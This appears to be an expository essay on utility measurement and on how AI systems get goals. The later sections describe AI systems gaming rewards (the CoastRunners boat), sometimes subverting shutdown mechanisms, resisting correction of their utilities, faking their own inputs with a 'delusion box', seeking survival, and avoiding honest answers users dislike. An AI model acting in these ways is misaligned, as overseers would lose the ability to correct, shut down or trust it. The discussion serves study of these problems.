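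Real answers vary widely. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) reanalyses a 2003 experiment in Zurich, in which 179 people valued a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs. The lottery's expected value was 19 francs, but the average certainty equivalent was 15.16, and individual answers ran from 1 franc to 20. For someone who gave the average answer, the last 4.84 francs would account for nearly a quarter of the prize but only a twentieth of its utility. Rabin's argument about small bets suggests that the value of extra money can't fall that quickly, so the answers must also reflect something else, such as a dislike of risk itself or difficulty with the question.

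### Trading years for health

The time trade-off method avoids probabilities by asking people how many years of life they would give up for full health. If someone is indifferent between ten years with frequent headaches and seven years in full health, life with the headaches has a utility of 7/10, or 0.7.

This calculation assumes that every healthy year adds the same utility. If the utility of a healthy life grew with the square root of its length, the same answer would give the headaches a utility of about 0.84. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* explains that time trade-off answers partly reflect how people feel about the timing of their years, just as standard gamble answers partly reflect how they feel about risk. Answers also depend on the period the question covers. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members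 of the British public to rate three states of arthritis with both methods. The utilities tended to be lower when the questions covered people's remaining life expectancy than when they covered ten years.

Governments nevertheless rely on these numbers. Health economists multiply the utility of each state of health by the years a patient spends in it, and compare treatments by the total, measured in quality-adjusted life years. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues interviewed 1,200 British adults about 102 states of health, using a form of the time trade-off. They then used a statistical model to estimate values for all 3,125 states that a standard questionnaire can describe. The worst state has a value of −0.567, which means it is rated worse than death. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, adopted the new values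 in August 2026. It had argued that its previous values, from interviews in the early 1990s, probably no longer matched people's preferences.

Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both the new values and an earlier English set to the same 7,169 survey responses. The overall averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the new values and 0.885 with the earlier ones. But among people who rated their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313 respectively. A treatment that gave such people a year of full health would therefore appear about 10% more valuable under the new values. There is no external standard for judging which set is more accurate. Adding up the results across patients also treats a year of full health as equally valuable to everyone, and people's preferences between their own options can't establish that.

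### Questions that cancel the probabilities

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe designed a method that works even if people misjudge or distort probabilities. In one of the experiments that Wakker and Deneffe report in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, people imagined choosing between two foreign investments before an election. These are the payoffs in thousands of marks:

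| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | x₁ |

Each person chose the value of x₁ that would make the two investments equally good. If p is the weight they give to candidate 2 winning, then

p × [U(x₁) − U(100)] = (1 − p) × [U(80) − U(10)]

The next question put x₁ in place of 100 and asked for a new amount, x₂, which gives

p × [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] = (1 − p) × [U(80) − U(10)]

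The right-hand sides are the same, so going from 100 to x₁ adds as much utility as going from x₁ to x₂. We don't need to know p, or even assume it is a probability, as long as it stays the same from one question to the next. The method therefore also works for Buchak's agents, who weight good results by a function of their probability, because candidate 2's victory brings the better result in every question.

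Thirteen finance researchers answered four of these questions. Starting from 100,000 marks, their answers averaged about 215,000, 345,000, 503,000 and 709,000. Each step adds the same utility, but the steps grow from 115,000 marks to 206,000, so extra money adds less and less utility. The method takes more questions than the standard gamble, and an error in one answer carries over into the next.

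Wakker and Deneffe then used standard gambles to measure the utilities of the first three amounts again, with the starting amount as the worst prize and the fourth as the best. They did the same for years of life, in a version about choosing an operation. Someone who maximises expected utility should get the same utilities from both methods.

| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
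| Utility from the trade-off method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Standard gamble, money (35 people) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Standard gamble, years of life (20 people) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The gap is largest for years of life. An agent who squares probabilities, like the one who gave the common Allais answers, would have answered 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87 in the standard gambles. These answers are close to the averages for years of life, but not to the averages for money.

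The difference can change a doctor's advice. In the medical version, the scale ran from 6 years of life to about 31, and the first step was about 11. Suppose one operation gives 11 years for certain and another gives an even chance of 6 or 31. The gamble is better by the trade-off utilities, 0.50 to 0.25, but the sure 11 years is better by the standard gamble utilities, 0.54 to 0.50. Wakker and Deneffe developed their method for advising people who want to follow expected utility, and for them the trade-off utilities are the better guide. But a typical patient in the experiment had just said that an even chance of 31 years wasn't good enough to give up a sure 11. A doctor who still recommends the gamble is treating that caution as a mistake, and anyone who agrees with Buchak will say it isn't.

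### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a more basic inconsistency. They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, a pattern called preference reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but the reversals persisted under stronger incentives and stricter controls.

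Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested 184 people on two bets with real prizes. The likely bet gave an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot gave a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between them eight times and stated the value of each bet four times. Most of them, 117 people, usually chose the likely bet but valued the long shot more highly, and only one person did the opposite. Eighty-five people chose the likely bet all eight times while valuing the long shot at more than £12, the most the likely bet could pay.

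The participants valued the long shot at £18.32 on average and the likely bet at £8.87. Someone who held those values and made the usual choice of the likely bet could pay £18 for the long shot, swap it for the likely bet, sell that for £8.87, and end up about £9 poorer. This resembles the dean's money pump, but the participants' choices were rarely cyclic. Loomes and Pogrebna also inferred each bet's value by having participants choose repeatedly between it and various guaranteed sums. The long shot's average value then fell to £6.55, while the likely bet's was £8.18, and only 13 people still showed a reversal. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from asking people to name a value.

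Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people asked to put a money value on a bet start from its top prize and don't adjust far enough downwards. On this view, people often have no settled value for a bet and construct one when asked, influenced by whatever the question makes prominent. If so, an interviewer who measures utilities is partly creating them. Loomes and Pogrebna don't assume that either the choices or the stated values reveal people's true preferences.

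Other economists reply that people may have stable preferences but make errors in expressing them. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer of two bets but takes more care when choosing between them than when pricing them. Then 90% might choose the safer bet while only 60% give it a higher price, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of choices and valuations such errors could produce. They examined 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. People seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing in 70–80% of them, but the results were clearly incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones.

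But that test compares only group totals. The two recent papers had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, and O'Donoghue and colleagues used these records for a more powerful test, which assumes that preferences and errors follow bell curves. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 data sets. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when valuing in the other half, so no single correction would work for all the sets. Random error probably explains many apparent reversals, but it does not explain well the 85 people who always chose one bet and valued the other at more than the first could pay.

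Practice may make the prices people put on bets more consistent with their choices between them. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) found that by the fifth round of an auction, people's bids generally agreed with their choices. But few people get to practise choosing between operations.

### Why the best option disappoints

Random errors cause a problem when someone uses the measurements to choose, even if the errors are equally likely in either direction. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate and expects to get that value will therefore be disappointed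 by 0.85 on average.

This happens because an option is more likely to come first if its error is positive. The effect is weaker when one option really is much better than the rest, because it can then win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected a mistake in their simulation that had made the effect seem to fade too quickly:

| Gap between each option and the next | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
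|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what we would have expected before making it, and to move unreliable estimates further. Suppose options of this kind are worth m on average, with a standard deviation of s, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of e. If both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

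m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

If m is 0 and s and e are both 1, we should halve every estimate. With three such options, the highest estimate averages about 1.20, but that option's actual value averages about 0.60, so halving removes the disappointment.

In that case the correction doesn't change which option ranks first, because it halves all the estimates. It can still change the decision, for example if the alternative is a sure thing worth 0.8. It can also change the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose option A's estimate is 3 with an error of 2, and option B's is 2 with an error of 0.5. With m at 0 and s at 1, A's corrected estimate is 0.6 and B's is 1.6, so B is the better choice.

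The correction depends on good figures for m and s. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, observes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one of his own both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate those figures from the whole set of options. This works well for a hundred similar investments, but an analyst assessing a single unusual project has to choose a prior with little evidence. The more uncertain the estimate, the more the answer depends on that choice.

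### When should we act on people's stated preferences?

Preferences can also be stable and accurately measured but based on a false belief. Suppose the traveller prefers Rome only because she wrongly thinks the museums in Paris are closed. We can ask her about "Paris with the museums open" to measure a utility that doesn't depend on her mistake, then correct the probability that they are open and recalculate. It is harder to help someone who is wrong about what an outcome would be like. For example, a healthy person who imagines going blind may think only of what they would lose, and not of the skills they would learn.

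The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. This works well for the museums, because the traveller would quickly agree that she had been mistaken. It is less clear how to apply the proposal when people can learn the facts only through an experience that changes what they want. Someone who has been blind for years knows much more about blindness than most of the public, but may also have stopped hoping for things they once valued. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration*, a review of research on an eye disease, mentions a debate about whose values researchers should use. The British figures come from the general public, most of whom have never lived in the worst states they were asked to judge.

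The philosopher Jon Elster compared some changes of preference to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A girl who has never had any prospect of going to school may sincerely say that she doesn't care about it. A government that relied on such answers would spend the least on the people with the fewest opportunities. But people also adapt in ways that improve their lives, and a blind person who has learned to live well isn't deceiving themselves. One test is whether the person would keep the preference if the better option became available and they had time to try it.

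Economists who treat preference as only a disposition to choose can hardly make this kind of criticism. But most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think of a preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices, and a judgment can be mistaken. Rowen and colleagues went a little way toward correcting such mistakes by leaving out answers that participants said they would reconsider, though this can't catch mistakes participants haven't noticed. An adviser who goes further and corrects a patient's preferences should have good evidence that the patient would accept the correction, because otherwise the choice reflects the adviser's own preferences.

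## Should a machine be given rules, a fixed goal, or learned preferences?

A doctor measures the utilities a patient already has, but a machine's designers have to decide what, if anything, it should maximise. Russell and Song teach students at Berkeley that designers "hard-wire utilities and let behaviors emerge", and ask why designers don't prescribe the behaviour instead.

### Prescribing behaviour

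A programmer can write the rules for playing noughts and crosses as a lookup table that lists a move for each position, because the game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions. Anyone can check every entry, and the program will never make a move that isn't in the table. The programmer could instead give a program utilities of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and let it search for the best move. Both programs play perfectly, but only the one that searches could also play on a larger board if someone gave it the new rules. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, so nobody could write a lookup table for it.

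*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the more practical example of a program that handles refunds for an online shop. It can pay at once, refuse, or ask the customer to post the item back. Suppose postage costs the shop €2 and an inspection always reveals whether the item is faulty. The designers might write a rule to pay at once for anything under €15 and inspect everything else. Staff can then predict what the program will do, and an auditor can check whether it followed the rule. But the rule ignores how likely the customer is to be lying. A program that minimises expected cost would inspect a €10 item if the chance of a false claim was above 20%, and a €100 item if it was above 2%. If postage went up, the program would raise these thresholds without needing a new rule.

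Now suppose a customer reports a leaking battery that cost €30. The rule requires the customer to put it in the post, because whoever wrote it didn't think of dangerous goods. The cost-minimising program may make the same mistake, since its goal covers only money. Maximising expected utility leads to sensible decisions in unforeseen cases only if the utilities include whatever matters in those cases. Minimising cost may also mean refusing honest customers who are unlikely to complain, which a rule could easily prevent.

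### A goal that leaves something out

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it earn a high score by crashing round in circles.

In work first presented in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine maximises a goal that mentions only some of them. Their example is a website that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. Attention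 and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so they program the machine to maximise only the first two attributes. Suppose the site starts with plenty of the other two:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's goal | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
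| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine helps at first, because the site starts with little revenue or engagement. After the halfway point, each further gain takes away more value than it adds. The machine continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, because it can trade whatever remains of either for more of what its goal includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that whenever such a process settles down, the unmentioned attributes end up at their minimum. The loss is small here because the minimum is zero. If well-being could fall far enough below zero, people could end up worse off by any amount. This general result requires, roughly, that pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually lowers total utility, whatever happens to the others. The condition fails if giving up a point of well-being always adds exactly one point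 of revenue, because the total then stays the same.

NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how far the result applies to real systems. The concern is reasonable, because companies revise their metrics, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that updating the goal over time can prevent the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. In the table, that would mean stopping halfway. But the designers would have to measure the omitted attributes to know where halfway is, and they omitted those attributes because they were hard to measure.

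A goal can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses goals that reward a means to the real aim as well as the aim itself. Suppose a machine earns 100 points for reaching its aim but needs 1,000 steps to reach it again, an average of about 0.1 points a step. If the designers also give it 5 points for each step it spends at a useful intermediate point, it will score far more by staying there for ever.

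### Inferring aims from behaviour

Designers who can't list everything people value might have the machine work it out from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns behaviour that earns a high total of rewards, which are numbers attached to states and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for this in 2000, recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every course of action then ties for best.

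Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change any choice. More observation can remove some of the rest. A clerk who refunds an honest customer may care about fairness or may just want to avoid complaints, and we can tell which by watching how the clerk treats a customer who is too shy to complain.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation isn't enough if the person makes mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a clerk refunds nearly every caller who sounds upset, including many who are lying. All of these descriptions fit:

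| What the clerk wants | How the clerk pursues it |
|---|---|
| To comfort upset callers | Well |
| To pay only honest callers | Badly, because tears are persuasive |
| To make upset callers feel worse | As badly as possible |
| Nothing (every reward is zero) | The clerk would behave this way whatever the rewards were |
| To do exactly what the clerk does | Perfectly |

A program that took over the job would be generous if it learned the first description and strict if it learned the second. The last description works like the utility function that made the dart-thrower consistent.

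Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description favours the wrong ones. Every description has to contain enough information to reproduce the clerk's behaviour, and the last two contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of the clerk's aims and biases is longer because it needs more detail. Reversing both the aims and the planner, as in the third description, adds almost no length.

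Many methods instead assume that people usually choose the better action and make random slips, but people's errors are often systematic. On this assumption, someone who puts off a dental appointment every week for a year would seem not to care about their teeth. Most of us would recognise procrastination, and we would probably agree that the lying callers had fooled the clerk. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and where they go wrong, and that designers will have to build some of these in. Designers whose machines learn from behaviour therefore don't have to specify people's aims, but they still have to specify how aims lead to behaviour.

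### Scores from pairwise choices

Developers of chatbots usually ask people directly. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that an annotator picks answer i over answer j is

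P(i over j) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the two scores. Only the gap between them matters. If the scores are 2 and 1, annotators should pick the first answer 73% of the time. If a third answer scores 0, they should pick the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time.

These scores resemble utilities, but the gap between two answers' scores depends on how reliably annotators pick one over the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. If 99% of them prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is about 4.6. If only 60% recognise the safer of two pieces of medical advice, the gap is about 0.4, although far more is at stake. The standard gamble avoids this problem because it measures how much risk a person would take to get the better outcome.

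The formula also assumes that one set of scores explains everybody's choices. If 60% of annotators always want a formal tone and 40% always want a friendly one, formal answers get the higher score, and a chatbot that maximises the score will be formal with everyone. If three equal groups instead rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, as they would be if everyone were indifferent, even though nobody is. Developers can fit separate scores for each group, but they still have to decide how much weight each group gets.

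### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't aim at preferences at all. A person's choice between two answers leaves out the reasons for it, and a single score implies that people can trade any value against any other. They propose that the people affected by a machine negotiate standards suited to its social role, and that designers align the machine with those standards. On this view, the refund program should treat customers as a fair clerk would, even if its owner would rather deny refunds to honest customers who won't complain.

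Defenders of preferences can reply that the standards themselves come from preferences. People have preferences about how clerks and chatbots should behave, as well as about particular answers, and negotiation is a way of combining them. That seems right, but it weakens the defenders' position, because annotators who compare two answers don't reveal those broader preferences. It also doesn't follow that a single utility function could represent whatever people agreed on.

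### Do language models have utilities?

Training may also give a model preferences that nobody chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer, and fitted utilities to the choices with a formula similar to Bradley–Terry. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

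Some results were disturbing. In GPT-4o's answers, for example, one life in Japan seemed to be worth about as much as ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such ratios from curves on which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. If a model's answers depend only weakly on the number of lives, these curves turn even a slight preference between countries into a large ratio.

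*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also tested how GPT-4o compares lives in 11 countries. The model favoured some countries when it had to choose, but when "no preference" was an option, it chose that for every pair. The forced choices are therefore weak evidence that the model would trade ten lives for one. They still need an explanation, because an indifferent chooser should favour each country half the time once the order of the options is balanced. Defenders of the original method can also point out that economists often force choices.

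Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped and checked that the answer stayed the same. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a lottery between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and checked that the model switched from the $20 to the lottery exactly once. Models that reason in writing before they answer obeyed the axioms more often than models that answer at once. But the prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximise money, so a model could pass by working out which option paid more on average. These two tests therefore measure arithmetic more than preference. In one example without that instruction, a small model was offered $20 or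 $30. It went back and forth over whether it should be indifferent because it couldn't receive money, then chose the $30.

Later studies suggest that models' rankings are more stable than the strength of their preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and every model was risk averse. But changing an investment's place in the list could change its measured value, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two to the other. These effects changed choices mainly when two options were nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have whatever degree of risk aversion they specified, so developers can deliberately set at least this part of a utility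 function.

Stricter tests count against a single ranking. Suppose a model has one ranking and makes random errors. If it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues tested this by asking seven models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models contain several consistent rankings and use different ones at different times. But the models also failed the test when comparing city populations, which have a correct order, so some of the failures may come from unreliable judgment rather than conflicting values.

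*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that 36 of 60 sets of moral choices by five models fitted a single ranking. The model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight of those sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) that no single utility function could reproduce six models' numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. This is a problem for any assistant that learns its user's utilities by asking a language model to estimate them.

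Most of these studies asked about choices with no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was dull, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. The same trend for work tasks was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant once Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias towards the first or second option listed. They doubt that developers trained these preferences deliberately, but couldn't check without access to the models before fine-tuning.

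Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may not act as a goal, in that a model may work no better for an outcome it ranks high than for one it ranks low. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of seven models' further choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other work, and told them that if theirs was the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over the work done for a low-ranked one 51% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better, because urging them to try hard produced the preferred work 77% of the time.

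### Machines that ask first

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a machine is safer if it remains unsure what people want. They start from a game in which a machine can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person veto it. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance that the person values the action at 10 and a 40% chance that they value it at −10. Acting has an expected utility of 2, and doing nothing has 0. Deferring has 6, because the person will veto a bad action. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, deferring is still worth 5. But if the machine is certain the action is worth 10, acting has an expected utility of 10 and deferring to the same fallible person has only 9, so the machine will act without asking, even if its certainty is unjustified. Using a single set of learned scores, with no measure of how uncertain they are, makes this mistake more likely.

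Gaps in people's preferences make the problem worse. An annotator who can't rank two answers but has to pick one may pick differently next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the machine, and a machine has less reason to defer to someone who seems irrational. They conclude that the machine should be able to represent people's preferences as incomplete. This is sensible, because a forced answer misrepresents what the annotator wants. But their argument concerns gaps in human preferences, whereas Thornley's approach to shutdown relies on gaps in the machine's own preferences.

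Benavoli and colleagues would instead give shutdown orders lexical priority, meaning the machine compares acts first by whether they obey the order and considers its task only to break ties. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. If obedience is just one more thing to weigh, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. Because no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience under lexical priority, lexical preferences violate continuity.

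This works well when the machine knows which acts obey the order. When it doesn't, a machine that applied the priority to probabilities would give up any task to reduce the chance of disobedience from one in a trillion to one in two trillion. It might do nothing but check whether an order had arrived. Designers could instead forbid acts that evade an order, but that would be a rule about behaviour, and they would have to specify in advance what counts as evading.

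## Should an agent be allowed to choose its own utilities?

Russell and Song also ask their students why designers don't let agents pick their own utilities. One difficulty is that an agent that maximises expected utility compares options by their utilities, so it must already have a utility function in order to choose one.

Suppose an agent can keep its present utilities or adopt a new function that gives every outcome 100. It will behave differently afterwards depending on which it chooses. We can score that behaviour in two ways:

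| | Keep present utilities | Adopt the new function |
|---|---|---|
| Score by its present utilities | 10 | 2 |
| Score by the utilities it will then have | 10 | 100 |

An agent that evaluates a change to its utilities by the ones it has now should keep them, because after the change it would stop working for what it now wants. If it instead uses the utilities it would have after the change, it should switch to ones that any outcome would satisfy.

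Suppose an agent with a utility of 10 switches to a function that gives every outcome 100. If utilities only represent preferences, the new function describes the same agent as one that gives every outcome zero, an agent that doesn't care what happens. The switch is a gain of 90 only if utility measures something real, such as pleasure, that we can compare before and after the change.

### Why agents protect their goals

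Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), posted on the site Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess program that should also play draughts and has to decide how much each game matters. Another tendency is to protect those goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it.

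Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when this argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will use at the next step. They compare agents that evaluate the future differently:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by the utilities it will then have, as in the bottom row of the table. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best policy is to adopt a function that gives everything the highest possible score.
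- A "realistic" agent uses its present utilities and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, as in the top row. They prove that it makes only harmless changes. Whatever it turns itself into will act as well, by the original utilities, as the original agent would have done.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utilities but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now. It would score both columns at 10, so it has no reason to avoid a change that ruins it.

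In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command. The realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's original utilities, so they call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well. The proof is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its future, not on its intelligence. But a realistic agent with the wrong utilities will resist attempts to correct them. If its designers meant its utilities to change as it learned what people want, it may also modify itself to stop learning.

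### Tampering with the evidence

The realistic chess player might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. This would give the player false evidence without changing its utility function.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility by giving agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to show itself the highest reward at every step, even if it isn't certain that the box works. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for an agent that expects 0.5.

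An agent that judges by its observations whether it has reached its goal uses the box to produce the observations that count as success. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it can learn nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the world can alter or delete the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best strategy for a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent that cares only about survival. The agent can use the box to get the maximum reward for as long as it exists, so only being switched off can reduce its total reward.

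In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard answers this problem by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its inputs. An agent that wants to win at chess then gains nothing from faking a win, provided it understands that the win is fake. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that agents with inaccurate models have more basic problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

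### Sour grapes

Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, does something similar to the hedonistic agent. Strohmaier and Messerli write in *Preference Change* that Elster thought such a change irrational when it merely happens to a person, but allowed that it can be rational when the person plans it. They note that the philosopher Donald Bruckner disagrees with Elster about unplanned changes.

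An agent's present preferences can explain why it matters whether a change in preferences is planned. A singer who has permanently lost her voice may dislike spending every day longing to perform. If she sets out to care less about singing and more about teaching, she is choosing a life she already prefers to one of constant longing. The fox who stops wanting the grapes he thinks he can't reach hasn't made any such comparison. He may also be wrong about what he can reach, and once he stops wanting the grapes, he won't look for another way to get them.

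People adapt to their past choices as well as to their limits. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021) argue that when people realise they made a mistake, they may change their goals, attitudes or beliefs to justify it. Someone who has bought an expensive ticket to a dull concert might decide to start liking difficult music. The purchase then looks better, but only because they are judging it by a taste they adopted to justify it.

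### Tastes that pay

Changing one's utilities can also be a good way to get what one already wants, if other people can see the change. Suppose a company has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war. The profits in millions of dollars are:

| | Incumbent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
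| Rival enters, incumbent shares | 4 | 4 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | 1 | −2 |

An incumbent who cares only about money would share the market, because sharing yields $4 million and fighting yields only $1 million. The rival foresees this and enters. But suppose the incumbent enjoys a price war as much as an extra $5 million. Fighting is then worth $6 million to the incumbent and sharing only $4 million, so the threat to fight is credible. The rival stays out, and the incumbent makes $10 million. An owner who cares only about money would therefore pay up to $6 million to acquire a visible love of fighting.

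The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own freedom to act. Robert Frank later suggested that emotions such as anger and guilt work this way, because others can often see them and adjust their behaviour. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that criminal AI systems may likewise agree to add law-abiding terms to their utilities to avoid imprisonment.

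The proof about realistic agents doesn't cover these cases, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations can't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption is false if the rival can inspect the incumbent's preferences. The incumbent then does better, as measured by its original utilities, if it gives them up.

The advantage depends on the rival being able to see the new preferences. If the rival can't, and thinks there is an even chance that the incumbent enjoys fighting, entering has an expected profit of ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = $1 million, so the rival enters. An incumbent who enjoys fighting then makes $1 million instead of $4 million. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a related conclusion in 2007 about populations in which the preferences that earn the most become more common. They found that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, stable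 behaviour is the same as if everyone cared only about their own material payoff.

The change also has to be genuine, so the incumbent can't reverse it when it stops being useful. If a reckless rival enters anyway, the incumbent will gladly start a ruinous price war.

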